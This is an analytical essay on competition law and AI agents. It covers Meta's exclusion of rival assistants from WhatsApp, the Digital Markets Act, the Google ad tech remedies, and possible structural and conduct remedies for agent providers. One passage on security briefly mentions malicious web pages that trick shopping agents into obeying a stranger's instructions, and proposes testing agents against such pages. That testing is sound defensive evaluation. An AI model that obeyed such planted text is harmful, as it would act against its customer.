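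In July 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating how Meta had placed Meta AI inside WhatsApp. In December, it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the investigation continued. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own investigation the same month, initially excluding Italy to avoid duplication.

In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, and in May it offered them one free month, as Hancock, in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, reported. The Commission was not satisfied. On June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes three findings that led to the order:

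- Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging apps in Europe since at least January 2023.
- It appeared to abuse that position by closing an interface that it had built for other companies and previously kept open to them.
- The harm to the young market for AI assistants could become irreversible before the investigation ended.

These are provisional findings, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. The order lasts until the Commission decides, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

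The Commission rarely imposes interim measures and had last done so in 2019. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, its competition chief, Ribera (2026), argued that the order was a light burden because it only required Meta to return to its earlier practice. This makes the case easier than one where a regulator asks a company to open something that was always closed.

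Meta says the Commission is letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company calling this "regulatory overreach". The complaint about price is fair, because messaging companies aren't expected to carry unlimited traffic for free, but it is a much weaker defence of the original policy, which excluded rivals at any price.

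Meta also argued that assistants didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, which MLex summarises in *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. An appeal does not suspend the order unless the court says so.

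### Did rival assistants need WhatsApp?

The final case may depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants and whether losing it eliminates effective competition, according to a legal analysis that PYMNTS summarised. On a strict view, Meta would have a good defence, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT in its own app.

However, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in *Alphabet v AGCM* (2025). Google had refused to let an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies to use, refusing an app access can be unlawful even if the app could survive without that access. The Commission's point that Meta built the WhatsApp interface for others probably reflects this judgment.

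A regulator could also measure how much access to WhatsApp matters to rival assistants. The Italian order presumably kept rivals on WhatsApp in Italy while the ban applied elsewhere, so the regulator can compare Italy with other countries. Suppose an assistant had 100,000 weekly users in Italy and 100,000 in Spain before the ban, counting both its own app and WhatsApp. Two months later it has 110,000 in Italy and 70,000 in Spain. If its user numbers in Spain would otherwise have grown as they did in Italy, the ban left it with 40,000 fewer users there, or 36 percent fewer.

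If Spanish users had moved to the assistant's own app, the total would have stayed near 110,000 and WhatsApp would have mattered little. WhatsApp's importance will probably differ between assistants, because a famous one can persuade people to install an app, while a small one may depend on reaching them through apps they already use. Ribera named Luzia and Poke as examples of smaller assistants that used WhatsApp.

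### How the Digital Markets Act reaches assistants

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that sets fixed duties for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission can enforce these duties without proving that a company abused a dominant position. The services the law can cover include "virtual assistants", defined as software that handles requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls devices. An agent that buys from shops seems to fit this definition, while a chatbot that only answers questions fits it less well.

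The duties apply only once the Commission designates a particular service. The law presumes that a large company's service qualifies if it has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. Muse and Dots are too new to meet that test, although the Commission can also designate a service after a market investigation. By early 2026 it had not designated any assistant.

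The law can also help agents indirectly by imposing duties on the platforms they rely on. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, has. The agent does not need to be designated for these duties to apply, because Android is already designated.

WhatsApp is designated too, but its main duty to connect with others covers only rival messaging services, not AI assistants. This is probably one reason the Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta.

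The Act also bars a gatekeeper from making people sign up for a second service of a kind the Act covers before they can use a designated one. This rule resembles the law on tying but requires much less proof. The second service need not be designated if it has enough users to meet the Act's thresholds. A provider that let people use its designated marketplace only after they signed up for its agent could therefore break the rule before the Commission had designated the agent.

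### When a provider restricts its own clients

No regulator has yet accused an agent's provider of barring clients from other tools. The AdX–DFP tie suggests looking for a company that runs a popular shopping agent, also sells software to shops, and sends the agent's orders only to shops that use that software.

Suppose Muse placed orders directly with shops that used Meta's business agent but sent users to an ordinary web page for all other shops. Those other shops could still sell to Muse's users, just as a website could still use AdX Direct. To test whether the web page is a workable alternative, a regulator could set up two identical shops, one with Meta's software and one with a competitor's, and send each the same 500 requests through Muse. If 450 requests led to an order at the first shop and 300 at the second, a shop that chose the competitor would get a third fewer orders from Muse.

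Some of that gap might come from a fault in the competitor's software, so the regulator should run the same test with another company's agent. If that agent completes 450 orders at both shops, the competitor's software works and the problem lies in how Muse connects to it.

The other legal elements are easier to check. Shops already buy this kind of software separately, for instance from Shopify, so it is a separate product. The provider's power over shops depends on how many of the agent's orders they would keep if they refused to deal with the provider.

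A provider can restrict shoppers as well. Its terms of service could bar them from letting a second agent see the first one's proposals, perhaps on grounds of confidentiality. A second agent is one of the few ways a shopper can learn about the $425 offer behind a $450 purchase, so this restriction would matter more than it appears to. A regulator should check the terms for such clauses and ask what the provider would lose by removing them.

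### Testing a platform's reasons

Platforms usually cite security, fraud, technical costs or lost advertising when they block rival agents or tools. Each of these can be a real problem. The most useful check is whether the platform accepts the same risk from its own agent, because a rule meant to prevent harm should apply to anyone who could cause it.

A platform may cite security as a reason to shut out rival agents. An agent with a customer's password can do a lot of damage if it makes a mistake, or if text on a malicious page tricks it into following a stranger's instructions. The platform's own agent reads the same pages and can be tricked in the same way, so a regulator could test both agents on the same malicious pages and count the failures. The platform may know more about its own agent's defences, but then it should be able to say which defences it requires and admit any outside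 agent that has them.

A total ban is hard to justify if a narrower rule would work, such as requiring the customer to approve each payment. In return, agents would have to identify themselves, because a shop can't apply a safety rule to an agent it can't recognise. Perplexity weakened its case on this point by refusing to identify its assistant. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block, as Perplexity knew, so a fair arrangement would forbid the shop to use an agent's identity except to enforce published safety rules.

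A shop that blocks outside agents because of fraud should have records of disputed orders. Suppose it reports 40 disputes in 10,000 orders from an outside agent and 10 in 10,000 from its own. The 95 percent interval for the difference is about 16 to 44 disputes per 10,000 orders, so the outside agent is clearly riskier. If the figures were 12 and 10, the interval would run from about −7 to 11, and the shop would not have shown a difference. The regulator should compare similar orders, because an agent that people use to buy phones will attract more fraud than one they use to buy soap.

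**Technical costs.** Meta's policy banned general-purpose assistants but allowed other businesses' automated systems. Ribera gave online travel agents as an example. If message volume were the problem, a volume limit would solve it, and it would apply to both a busy travel agent and a small AI assistant. The category Meta banned matches its competitors much better than it matches heavy users.

**Lost advertising.** A shop that sells sponsored places on its pages can lose income when AI agents shop for customers, since an agent may ignore the advertisements or, like the models that Allouah and colleagues tested, avoid sponsored products. If a shop earns $3 on a typical order and another $5 from the advertisements the customer sees on the way, it earns only $3 when an agent that ignores the advertisements places the order.

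The shop has a legitimate interest in that $5, but it could recover it by charging agents a fee instead of blocking them. The regulator can then look at the size of the fee, since $5 replaces what the shop lost, while $30 has the same effect as a ban. The Commission similarly found that Meta's fee was in practice equivalent to the earlier ban. A regulator should also check whether the shop's own agent shows advertisements. If it doesn't, the shop has already chosen to give up that income when the agent is its own.

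When a platform's records are poor, the timing of a ban can help show the reason for it. Meta let rival assistants operate on WhatsApp alongside its own until January 2026, so a regulator should ask what had changed by October 2025, when Meta announced the ban. Blocking agents is much easier to justify a week after a wave of fraudulent orders than a week before the platform launches its own agent. Internal messages from the period may settle the question, as they did with AdX's fee, so a regulator should ask for them early.

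## Choosing between a break-up and conduct rules

A regulator that has proved an abuse must then choose a remedy. A structural remedy changes who owns or controls a business, usually through a forced sale, while a conduct remedy sets rules for how the business behaves without changing its ownership. In the Virginia ad tech case, the government asked for both and Google offered only conduct rules, so Judge Brinkema had to decide whether rules would be enough.

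### The government's request

The government wanted Google to sell AdX within twelve months of the judgment. It also wanted Google to publish the code for DFP's "final auction logic", the part of the ad server that compares the offers for an ad space and picks a winner. A neutral body such as Prebid.org, the organisation behind the free software that most header bidding uses, would then have looked after the code. If competition had not returned after three years, Google would have had to sell the rest of DFP as well.

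Before the remedies trial, the U.S. Department of Justice called AdX, Google's ad exchange, and the auction logic in DFP, its ad server for publishers, the "chief weapons" of Google's campaign. It argued that each remedy it requested dealt with a separate harm. Selling AdX would leave Google with much less reason to favour it. Publishing the auction code would let websites check how DFP picks a winner, so Google could not quietly replace one preference with another. The possible sale of DFP would give Google a reason to make the other two measures work.

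The government's proposal would also have required Google to pay half of its revenue from AdX and DFP into a fund, according to Montoya's detailed critique of the ruling, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026). The fund would have supported the neutral body and helped websites pay to change ad servers. Montoya writes that the proposed rules would have lasted 15 years. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) gives ten years for the restrictions on conduct, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the request.

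The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) combined a sale of AdX, Google's ad exchange, with conduct rules because the sale would not have removed the need for them. Google would have kept running AdX until a buyer took over. The new owner could then have paid Google to send it more ad sales, much as a shop can pay the provider of a shopping agent to send it more customers.

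### Google's offer

Google proposed six years of monitored rules (PPC Land, 2026). It would send AdX's live bids to rival ad servers and drop the Unified Pricing Rules. It promised never to bring back First Look or Last Look, to give every route into AdX the same speed and data, and to take the same share of revenue whichever ad server a website used.

Google expanded its offer as the case went on. It first argued for only three years of supervision. In its post-trial brief, it added measures against evasion and promised the monitor access to its data, technology and employees. It also offered to give websites data about how DFP's final logic worked, as an alternative to publishing the code.

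In a statement on the ruling, the Department of Justice (2026) says that Google's executives repeatedly made new pledges on the witness stand. Google also committed that AdWords would not discriminate in its bidding. The department has an obvious interest in taking credit for these pledges. Still, Google made them while it faced a break-up, so a regulator may gain something by asking for a sale even if the court refuses.

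| Subject | Government's request | Google's offer | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdX | Sale within 12 months | Live bids for rival ad servers | No sale; live bids for Prebid and rival ad servers |
| DFP's final auction logic | Published code | Data about how it works | No published code; Google must explain its auctions |
| Rest of DFP | Sale if competition had not returned after three years | No sale | No sale |
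| Oversight | Independent trustee with full access to source code | Monitor with access to data, technology and staff | Monitor and technical committee |
| Length | 10 or 15 years | Six years | Six years |

### What the court ordered and what it left out

On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected all three structural requests and accepted most of the conduct rules with changes. The court unsealed her opinion two weeks later. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed".

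The main new duty is to connect AdX to Prebid and to other companies' ad servers. Suppose a website leaves DFP for a rival. When a page loads, Prebid requests bids from AdX and the other exchanges at the same time. AdX bids $1.20, the best of the others bids $1.00, and the rival ad server gives the space to AdX's advertiser. Previously, the website would have lost the live $1.20 bid when it left DFP. Google must also connect DFP to Prebid and share auction data with competitors.

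The court also restricted AdWords, even though the government had failed to prove a monopoly on the buyers' side. AdX drew much of its strength from AdWords bids that went almost nowhere else, so an order that covered only AdX and DFP would have left that source of power untouched. The Justice Department reads the ruling as confirming that remedies can cover products outside the monopolised markets.

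Montoya describes an exception to the AdWords rule that could be large. Google may not steer AdWords bids to its own AdX and DFP unless it is following advertisers' instructions to meet a return on their spending. Many advertisers give such instructions. A florist who asks for as many orders as possible from $500 leaves the choice of exchange to Google's software, and Google could defend almost any choice as the one that brings the most orders. A monitor could check Google's choices by offering similar ad spaces at the same price through AdX and a rival exchange. If AdWords bought 700 of 1,000 spaces through AdX, Google would have to show that those spaces worked better for advertisers.

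The data-sharing and interoperability duties do not apply to DV360, the tool behind Project Poirot. This is consistent with Judge Brinkema's earlier finding that Poirot was lawful, but it leaves Google a way to move large advertisers' money towards AdX. The rules also cover only display advertisements on ordinary websites, which excludes AdSense, mobile apps, video players, search and streaming services.

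The judge rejected almost all of the proposed rules to stop Google from retaliating against a company that complains or moves to a competitor, for example by giving it slower support. PPC Land reports that Teads, an advertising company, sued Google in August 2026 and then told investors that suing its largest business partner carried a risk of retaliation. Companies that depend on Google are the most likely to notice a breach of the conduct rules, so a monitor who can't protect them may hear about fewer breaches.

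### Why the judge refused a break-up

Google argued that no court had ever ordered a sale to remedy tying, and Judge Brinkema agreed that courts don't use sales for that purpose. Google also said that courts have historically reserved break-ups for unlawful mergers, and it called the sale of AdX "radical" and "unprecedented" (PPC Land's *DOJ and Google file final remedies proposals in ad tech antitrust case*). Earlier cases give this argument some support. In 2001 a federal appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft in two and asked for a clearer link between the company's unlawful conduct and its market power.

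The government relied on *United States v. Crescent Amusement* (1944). There, affiliated cinema companies used their power in towns without competition to get better films in towns where they had competitors, and the Supreme Court approved an order to separate them. Also, tying was only one of Google's violations, so the lack of a sale in past tying cases doesn't settle the remedy for its two monopolies.

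The judge also thought that a sale would be too complex and take too much work. The trial evidence on this was mixed. PPC Land reports testimony that Google would need about 24 months to publish the auction logic and 18 months to build the tools for moving websites' data. The government had allowed twelve months for the code, so its timetable was probably unrealistic. But internal documents showed that Google had studied shutting down AdX, publishing the auction logic and letting DFP bid into Prebid. These studies suggest that Google's staff considered a separation possible, though they don't prove that it would go smoothly.

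No company had committed to buying AdX, and one obvious candidate, Microsoft, would have faced an antitrust review of its own. Montoya replies that interested companies did testify, and said they could not commit before examining the business, as any buyer would. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but a harder problem remains.

AdX's value depends heavily on bids from AdWords, and the conduct rules require AdWords to bid elsewhere too. A buyer would have acquired a business about to lose its main advantage, which would have lowered the price and perhaps deterred some buyers.

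The same fact supports the judge's argument that a sale was not needed. If AdWords bids wherever its advertisers get the best result, the owner of AdX has much less power over websites. If it doesn't, the remedy fails, so the remedy depends heavily on the AdWords rule and its exception.

Judge Brinkema also worried about disruption. Small websites use DFP for free, and a separate owner might charge for it. Montoya objects that the market has stayed undisrupted only because a monopolist controls it. That objection is reasonable for large publishers with staff who can manage a change, but a small site would be harmed if it lost its free ad server.

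Delay also counted against a sale. PPC Land reports that the judge worried appeals would postpone a sale for years and that a three-to-five-year process could not keep up with the market. Google could start following conduct rules within about a year. Speed is a good reason to order rules now but a weaker reason to refuse a later sale, because the government's three-year trigger for selling the rest of DFP would have let the court see whether the rules had worked.

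The judge also considered AI, writing that it could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web, while accepting that it had affected this market less than search. Montoya answers that a similar prediction in the Google Search case has held up poorly. The judge's argument also has a gap. AI assistants may send fewer readers to websites, and Google's revenue from advertising on other companies' sites fell 4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, to $6.97 billion. But a website that has lost readers still needs an ad server and an exchange, and a shrinking market gives new competitors little reason to enter.

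### Can a court trust the rules?

The government's central objection was that Google would find ways around any rules. It presented evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced unpopular policies with others that had similar effects, and had violated remedies imposed by authorities in other countries. Judge Brinkema gave this evidence little weight. In her view, courts don't order a sale to guarantee that a company will have no reason to break the law again.

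In its post-trial brief, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that only a structural remedy would keep the court from becoming a "central planner" of the industry. A judge enforcing conduct rules may have to decide how fast AdX must respond, which data it must send, and whether a change to its software was an improvement or a way around the rules. Selling AdX would require fewer such decisions, at least after the first few years.

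Google claimed that the government's own economist thought conduct rules could be enough if they were well enforced. This is weak evidence of what the economist meant, because it is an opponent's summary. The condition that the rules be well enforced also matters more than the economist's reported concession, because the two sides mostly disagreed about whether anyone could enforce them well.

Jason Kint, who runs the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, argues that auction data was worth more to Google than revenue from display advertising (Rijo (2026), in *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes*). If Kint is right, selling AdX would not have removed everything Google gained, because Google would have kept software trained on years of bids.

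### The unsigned judgment

On October 2 the two sides filed a 41-page draft of the final judgment. Where they disagreed, they put both versions in square brackets for the judge to choose between (Rijo 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). She had apparently not signed it by late October.

The government wants Google to open AdX within 6 months, and Google wants 12. Under Google's wording, websites outside the US could wait up to 24 months, or longer if local law requires. The sides also disagree about the monitor's powers and access to data. Google also wants to add a clause stating that the rules for AdWords don't rest on any finding of market power, perhaps so that other plaintiffs can't use those rules as evidence against it.

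These details determine how long the remedy will last in practice. Judge Brinkema expects Google to finish the changes within 15 months, and the judgment takes effect 60 days after she enters it. If she signs on January 1, 2027, and every period runs from the effective date in early March, the connections would be complete by June 2028 and the rules would end in March 2033. Rivals would then have full access for four years and nine months. A website that waited 24 months would have four years.

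Google had already removed the Unified Pricing Rules in December 2025, nine months before the ruling, so websites can again set different floors for different buyers. The judge told the parties to start choosing the monitor and technical committee immediately. Rival exchanges still doubt that equal access will hold in practice, according to Rijo (2026) in *PubMatic CEO says Google needs up to 15 months to open AdX*.

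Both sides may appeal, and each has 60 days to do so after the court enters the judgment. Google has said since April 2025 that it will challenge the finding that it broke the law. The government has praised the ruling but left open an appeal against the refusal to order a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The rules would apply during an appeal unless a court paused them.

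### The European decisions

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for much the same conduct. It ordered Google to stop favouring its own services and to deal with the conflict of interest created by owning buying tools, selling tools and the exchange between them. Unlike Judge Brinkema, the Commission found that Google was also dominant in buying tools, including DV360, and it counted Project Poirot among the abuses.

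Google refused to sell any part of its business. In November 2025 it instead offered to allow separate price floors for individual buyers and to make longer commitments to work with rivals' tools. The Commission asked other companies for their views, and in January 2026 Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. By September the Commission had not decided whether to accept the offer. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, has signalled that a structural remedy seems necessary, and the competition lawyer Damien Geradin called the offer entirely useless.

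The Commission concluded that conduct rules would not be enough because Google had repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects. In the United States, Judge Brinkema heard similar evidence and concluded that they would be enough. Her ruling doesn't bind the Commission, but Thomas Höppner, a lawyer who has litigated against Google in Europe, expects it to have "some chilling effect" there.

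France tried conduct rules first. In June 2021 its competition authority fined Google €220 million for favouring its own ad server and its exchange, AdX, and made Google's commitments binding for three years. These required Google to make AdX work better with rival ad servers and to give websites that used header bidding better access to data. They closely resemble parts of the 2026 order.

The evidence on whether the French rules worked is indirect and mostly discouraging. The Commission found that Google's abuse in Europe lasted from 2014 to 2025, a period that includes all three years of the rules. In April 2025 Judge Brinkema found that the tie between AdX and DFP was still in place. Neither finding measures what changed in France. A better test would compare how many French websites left DFP after 2021 with how many did so in a similar country without the rules.

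An older European case is also discouraging. In 2017 the Commission ordered Google to treat rival price-comparison services as well as its own in search results, and left Google to work out how. In July 2026 a Stockholm court ordered Google to pay damages to Klarna after finding that Google's changes had never ended the abuse. PPC Land's account of the ruling suggests that a company that designs its own compliance can make many changes without ending the abuse, which matters for drafting remedies as well as choosing them.

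### The Google Search remedies

Judge Amit Mehta faced a similar choice in the Google Search case, a separate lawsuit over the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also rejected a complete ban on payments for default placement and a requirement to show users a choice of search engines. Google has to share some search data with competitors and supply them with search results and text advertisements. A technical committee helps to enforce these terms, which he summarised in a December 2025 opinion published by the U.S. Department of Justice.

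Digiday reports that the rules last six years and that the judge found the proposed protections against retaliation too vague to enforce and refused a general ban on self-preferencing. The two American remedies are therefore similar in length, and both courts rejected most anti-retaliation rules. The ad tech order goes further on self-preferencing because it targets named practices and the bidding of one product, which is probably easier to enforce than a general ban.

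The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). They want the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google is appealing too, and both sides asked the court to hear the case as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The ruling would not bind the court that hears any ad tech appeal, which covers a different region, but that court's judges would probably read it closely.

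Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out that American agencies have failed in all three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead. The Meta case failed because the government didn't prove a violation, so only the two Google cases show how judges choose a remedy after finding one. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that a regulator seeking a forced sale in an American court will need much stronger evidence than it would for conduct rules.

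### What to ask before seeking a sale

Conduct rules work only if someone can detect a breach. First Look is fairly easy to police, because a monitor can check whether DFP asked other exchanges for live bids before it sold a space to AdX. Speed is harder to police. If a rival ad server waits 200 milliseconds for bids and AdX takes 250 to answer, Google has sent the live bid the rule requires, but too late for it to count. The monitor would have to measure AdX's response times for DFP and for rivals, and keep measuring them after every software update.

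To deter a company from breaking a conduct rule, the penalty has to exceed *G*/*q*, where *G* is the yearly gain from cheating and *q* is the yearly chance of detection. Suppose a hidden preference for AdX would earn Google $40 million a year, and the monitor has a one in four chance of discovering it in any given year. Google would keep the preference for four years on average and earn $160 million, so a smaller penalty would not deter it. Over a six-year remedy, there is also an 18 percent chance that the monitor never finds the preference.

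A break-up reduces the gain, *G*, instead. If Google did not own AdX, it would gain nothing from sending ad sales there unless the new owner paid it to do so. A break-up is therefore most useful where *q* is low and the gain comes from ownership. It does much less where the gain comes from commissions, because a company can collect those from businesses it has never owned.

Whether the parts can run separately is partly an engineering question, and the company's own planning documents may be the best evidence, as they were with AdX. A regulator should also find out which part pays for the other. If fees from an exchange support a free ad server, the ad server will have to start charging once it is separate, and the regulator should estimate who would pay and how much. Websites might still be better off if the exchange's fee fell from 20 percent to 10. A site that sells $100,000 of ad space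 a month would save $10,000, more than the $2,000 it might pay for an ad server, but a site that sells $1,000 would save only $100.

A regulator can strengthen its case on potential buyers before trial by letting interested companies examine the business in confidence and make offers that depend on the final terms. This might have met Judge Brinkema's objection that no buyer had committed. The regulator should also ask whether each buyer would create a new competition problem and whether the business could survive without the seller's other products. A company can also be broken up without a sale. When AT&T broke up in 1984, its shareholders received shares in the new regional telephone companies, so the government did not have to find buyers for them.

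## Writing a remedy for a provider of AI agents

A court that decides to split a provider of AI agents could make it sell the businesses its agent chooses among, forbid it to serve or charge both sides of a sale, or give someone else control over how the agent ranks offers. Each option leaves some abuses in place, so most structural orders also need rules of conduct.

### Selling the marketplace or shop

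A provider that sells its marketplace, retail arm or advertising business no longer earns more when its agent favours that business. It also loses direct access to the business's information, such as the lowest prices its sellers will accept.

Selling the marketplace doesn't change the agent's model, so if the model learned to favor the marketplace's name during training, it will still do so after the sale. The provider would no longer profit from this bias but would have little reason to spend money removing it. A court should therefore order label-swap tests before and after the sale and make the provider correct any gap that remains. It should also stop the new owner from paying for the favorable treatment the marketplace used to get free.

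The government's plan for AdX indicates how much detail a sale order needs. The Department of Justice listed the source code, customer contracts and targeting data, and let the buyer decide whether to take the past bids. Google would have had 90 days to prepare documents for buyers and 180 days to identify the code that AdX shared with other Google products. The plan would also have banned Google from running another exchange for open-web display ads during ten years of supervision. Without a similar ban, an agent provider could sell its marketplace, open a new one and steer clients there within months.

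The *AMERICA Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would make this kind of separation automatic for companies with more than $20 billion a year in digital advertising. Such a company could not own an ad exchange together with a buying or selling tool, own both buying and selling tools, or own either kind of tool if it buys or sells ad space itself. Similar rules for agents would stop a large provider from owning a marketplace or a shop.

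The bill counts the total value of the ads a company handles if that exceeds its revenue. This matters for agents because OpenAI, for example, currently takes no cut of wallet purchases. A threshold based on fees would miss a provider that directs billions of dollars of spending for free. But if EMARKETER is right that AI-driven commerce is worth less than $50 billion this year, a provider would need more than 40 percent of it to reach $20 billion.

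Senator Mike Lee introduced a version of the bill in 2022 and a "functionally identical" one in 2023, according to Marketing Brew's *Senators introduce a new bill aimed at big ad tech* (2023). Congress Docket's *AMERICA Act* lists no action on the latest version since it went to committee in March 2025. NetChoice, a technology industry group, opposed an earlier version because it expected small businesses to pay more for less effective ads. That concern about losing integration is fair, but it depends on the owner of an integrated system passing the savings on.

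Supporters often compare ad tech with the US stock market, where brokers can own exchanges within limits. A summary from the Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Advertising Middlemen Endangering Rigorous Internet Competition Accountability (AMERICA) Act*, quotes a Google employee's analogy: "if Goldman or Citibank owned the NYSE". In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, proposed limits on brokers' ownership and voting in *Fair Administration and Governance of Self-Regulatory Organizations*. Exchanges' own rules now generally stop any one member from owning or voting more than 20 percent. In 2020 the SEC approved MEMX, an exchange that large brokers and trading firms founded together (*In the Matter of the Application of MEMX LLC*).

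A similar cap could let several agent providers share a marketplace without any of them controlling it. The cap would reduce each provider's gain from steering clients there, but as owners the providers might all still prefer their shared marketplace to outside shops.

### Serving or charging only one side

A remedy could let a provider keep its marketplace but require it to represent only one side in each sale. In the bicycle example, the seller would need another company's agent if the buyer used the provider's. No single company would then know both sides' limits. The provider could still favour its own products and act for several competing buyers or sellers.

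A ban on serving both the buyer and the seller in the same sale disrupts few sales while a provider is small. If 10 percent of buyers and 10 percent of sellers use the provider's agent, and they meet at random, it serves both sides in 1 percent of sales. If both shares are 60 percent, it serves both sides in 36 percent. The ban therefore disrupts more sales as the provider grows, which is also when the provider can do the most harm.

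A ban on payments from sellers goes further, because it removes the reason to favour a seller that the provider doesn't own. It also reduces the provider's income. If an agent charges sellers 5 percent, a client who spends $2,400 a year through it brings in $120, or $10 a month. The provider would have to get that money from a subscription or do without it. Some clients already pay it indirectly, because sellers add commissions to their prices.

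In March 2024, the EU imposed such a ban on stockbrokers by outlawing payment for order flow, in which a trading firm pays a broker to send it clients' orders. Germany, where these payments were most common, allowed them for domestic clients until June 30, 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn't* (2026), legislators reasoned that the conflict of interest starts when the broker decides which trading firms to connect to, and that disclosure can't cure it.

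The case of Robinhood, a US broker that advertised commission-free trading, gives some support for a ban on payment for order flow. The SEC (2020) found that Robinhood's customers had lost $34.1 million through worse prices, even after counting the commissions they saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. It charged trading firms unusually high rates, so the case is weaker evidence about brokers that take small payments. City AM's *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder* (2026) argues that trading firms compete for clients' orders and often give better prices than exchanges. Britain's regulator is reviewing its own ban, which is more than a decade old.

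German brokers had two years to prepare for the ban, and the regulator, BaFin, has already had to rule on ways around it. Both the preparation period and the workarounds have equivalents for AI agents.

| What a broker might do | BaFin's answer | What an agent provider might do |
|---|---|---|
| Have the trading firm pay the client, who passes the money to the broker | Banned | Have sellers pay clients a credit that goes towards the agent's subscription |
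| Have another firm carry out the orders and collect the payment | Banned | Have a partner run the checkout and collect from sellers |
| Route orders to its own group's trading venue, which charges fees well above market levels and its costs | Banned | Move seller payments into its marketplace's commission |
| Buy and sell shares with clients on its own account | Allowed, because the broker takes the risk | Buy goods and resell them to its clients |

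BaFin also bans payments that the broker passes on to clients in full, and the rule still applies when the client names the trading venue. This strictness avoids arguments about whether a particular payment did harm.

The ban also led brokers to build or buy their own trading businesses. Heise's *Trade Republic receives license for its own trading venue* (2026) reports that Trade Republic, a large German broker, got a licence for its own venue in January. Most customers of its competitor Scalable Capital already trade on a venue that Scalable Capital helped to build. A&O Shearman warns that the conflict of interest moves from where the broker sends an order to the price it charges. The change also requires capital and better price data, which small brokers may not be able to afford.

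Trade Republic says its software now compares live prices across exchanges and picks the best one, according to Finance Magnates' *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold*. It's too early to tell whether German investors pay less overall. But an agent provider that can't charge sellers would have a similar reason to buy a shop, so a court that bans these payments should also restrict, or at least monitor, the provider's own sales.

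### Giving someone else control of the ranking

A court could also leave ownership unchanged and have a neutral body run the rule that picks the winner, as the government proposed for DFP's auction logic. This would stop a provider from secretly adding points for sellers that pay, but it would not keep sellers' commissions from raising prices or the provider from misusing clients' budgets.

Separating the ranking of offers from the rest of the product is harder in an AI agent than in an ad server. When a language model reads eight product pages and picks one, there is no separate ranking program that a court could order the provider to hand over. The provider would have to redesign the agent so that the model only collects offers and turns the client's wishes into criteria such as price, delivery time and returns. An independent program would then rank the offers by those criteria.

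The provider could still influence the result through the agent's criteria. Suppose its marketplace sells a lamp for $58 that arrives tomorrow, and another shop sells the same lamp for $50 but takes three days. If the agent assumes that each day of waiting costs the client $3, the totals are $61 and $59, and it chooses the other shop. If it assumes $5 a day, the totals are $63 and $65, and it chooses the marketplace. The Department of Justice anticipated a similar problem in DFP, so its definition of auction logic included functions that adjust bids and calculate price floors.

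An order for agents should likewise cover the choice of shops to visit, the weights used to compare offers, and any filter that removes offers. Letting clients set the weights would help a little, but few people know how much they would pay to avoid a day's wait.

### What brokers' duties can and can't do

US stockbrokers have a duty of best execution, which means using reasonable diligence to get clients the best price available under the circumstances. FINRA's *Customer Order Handling*, guidance from the brokers' industry regulator, explains that a firm must review each order or run "regular and rigorous" reviews of its results. A good review, usually done quarterly, also covers markets to which the firm sends no orders. Similarly, a review of an AI agent that visits only some shops should compare its results with what the other shops offer. A broker can't pass the duty to another company,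 and it has to publish reports on where it sends orders and what it gets paid.

The duty has to be enforced. FINRA's examiners found that some firms never compared competing markets, some wrongly stated that they received no payments, and others said only that they "may" receive them. A similar report from an agent provider would be useful, but someone has to check it against sellers' records.

Prescriptive rules can also become outdated. Since 2005 a US rule has generally barred trading at a worse price than one displayed on another market. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap it because it had raised costs, made markets more complicated and limited brokers' choices (*Regulation NMS Reforms* (2026)). The SEC estimates that the change would save $22.8 million to $45.6 million a year and cost $40.9 million to make (Finance Magnates, *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*). These savings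 are small for such a large market, and the trading firm Citadel has warned that the repeal could cost investors money. Brokers would still have a duty of best execution.

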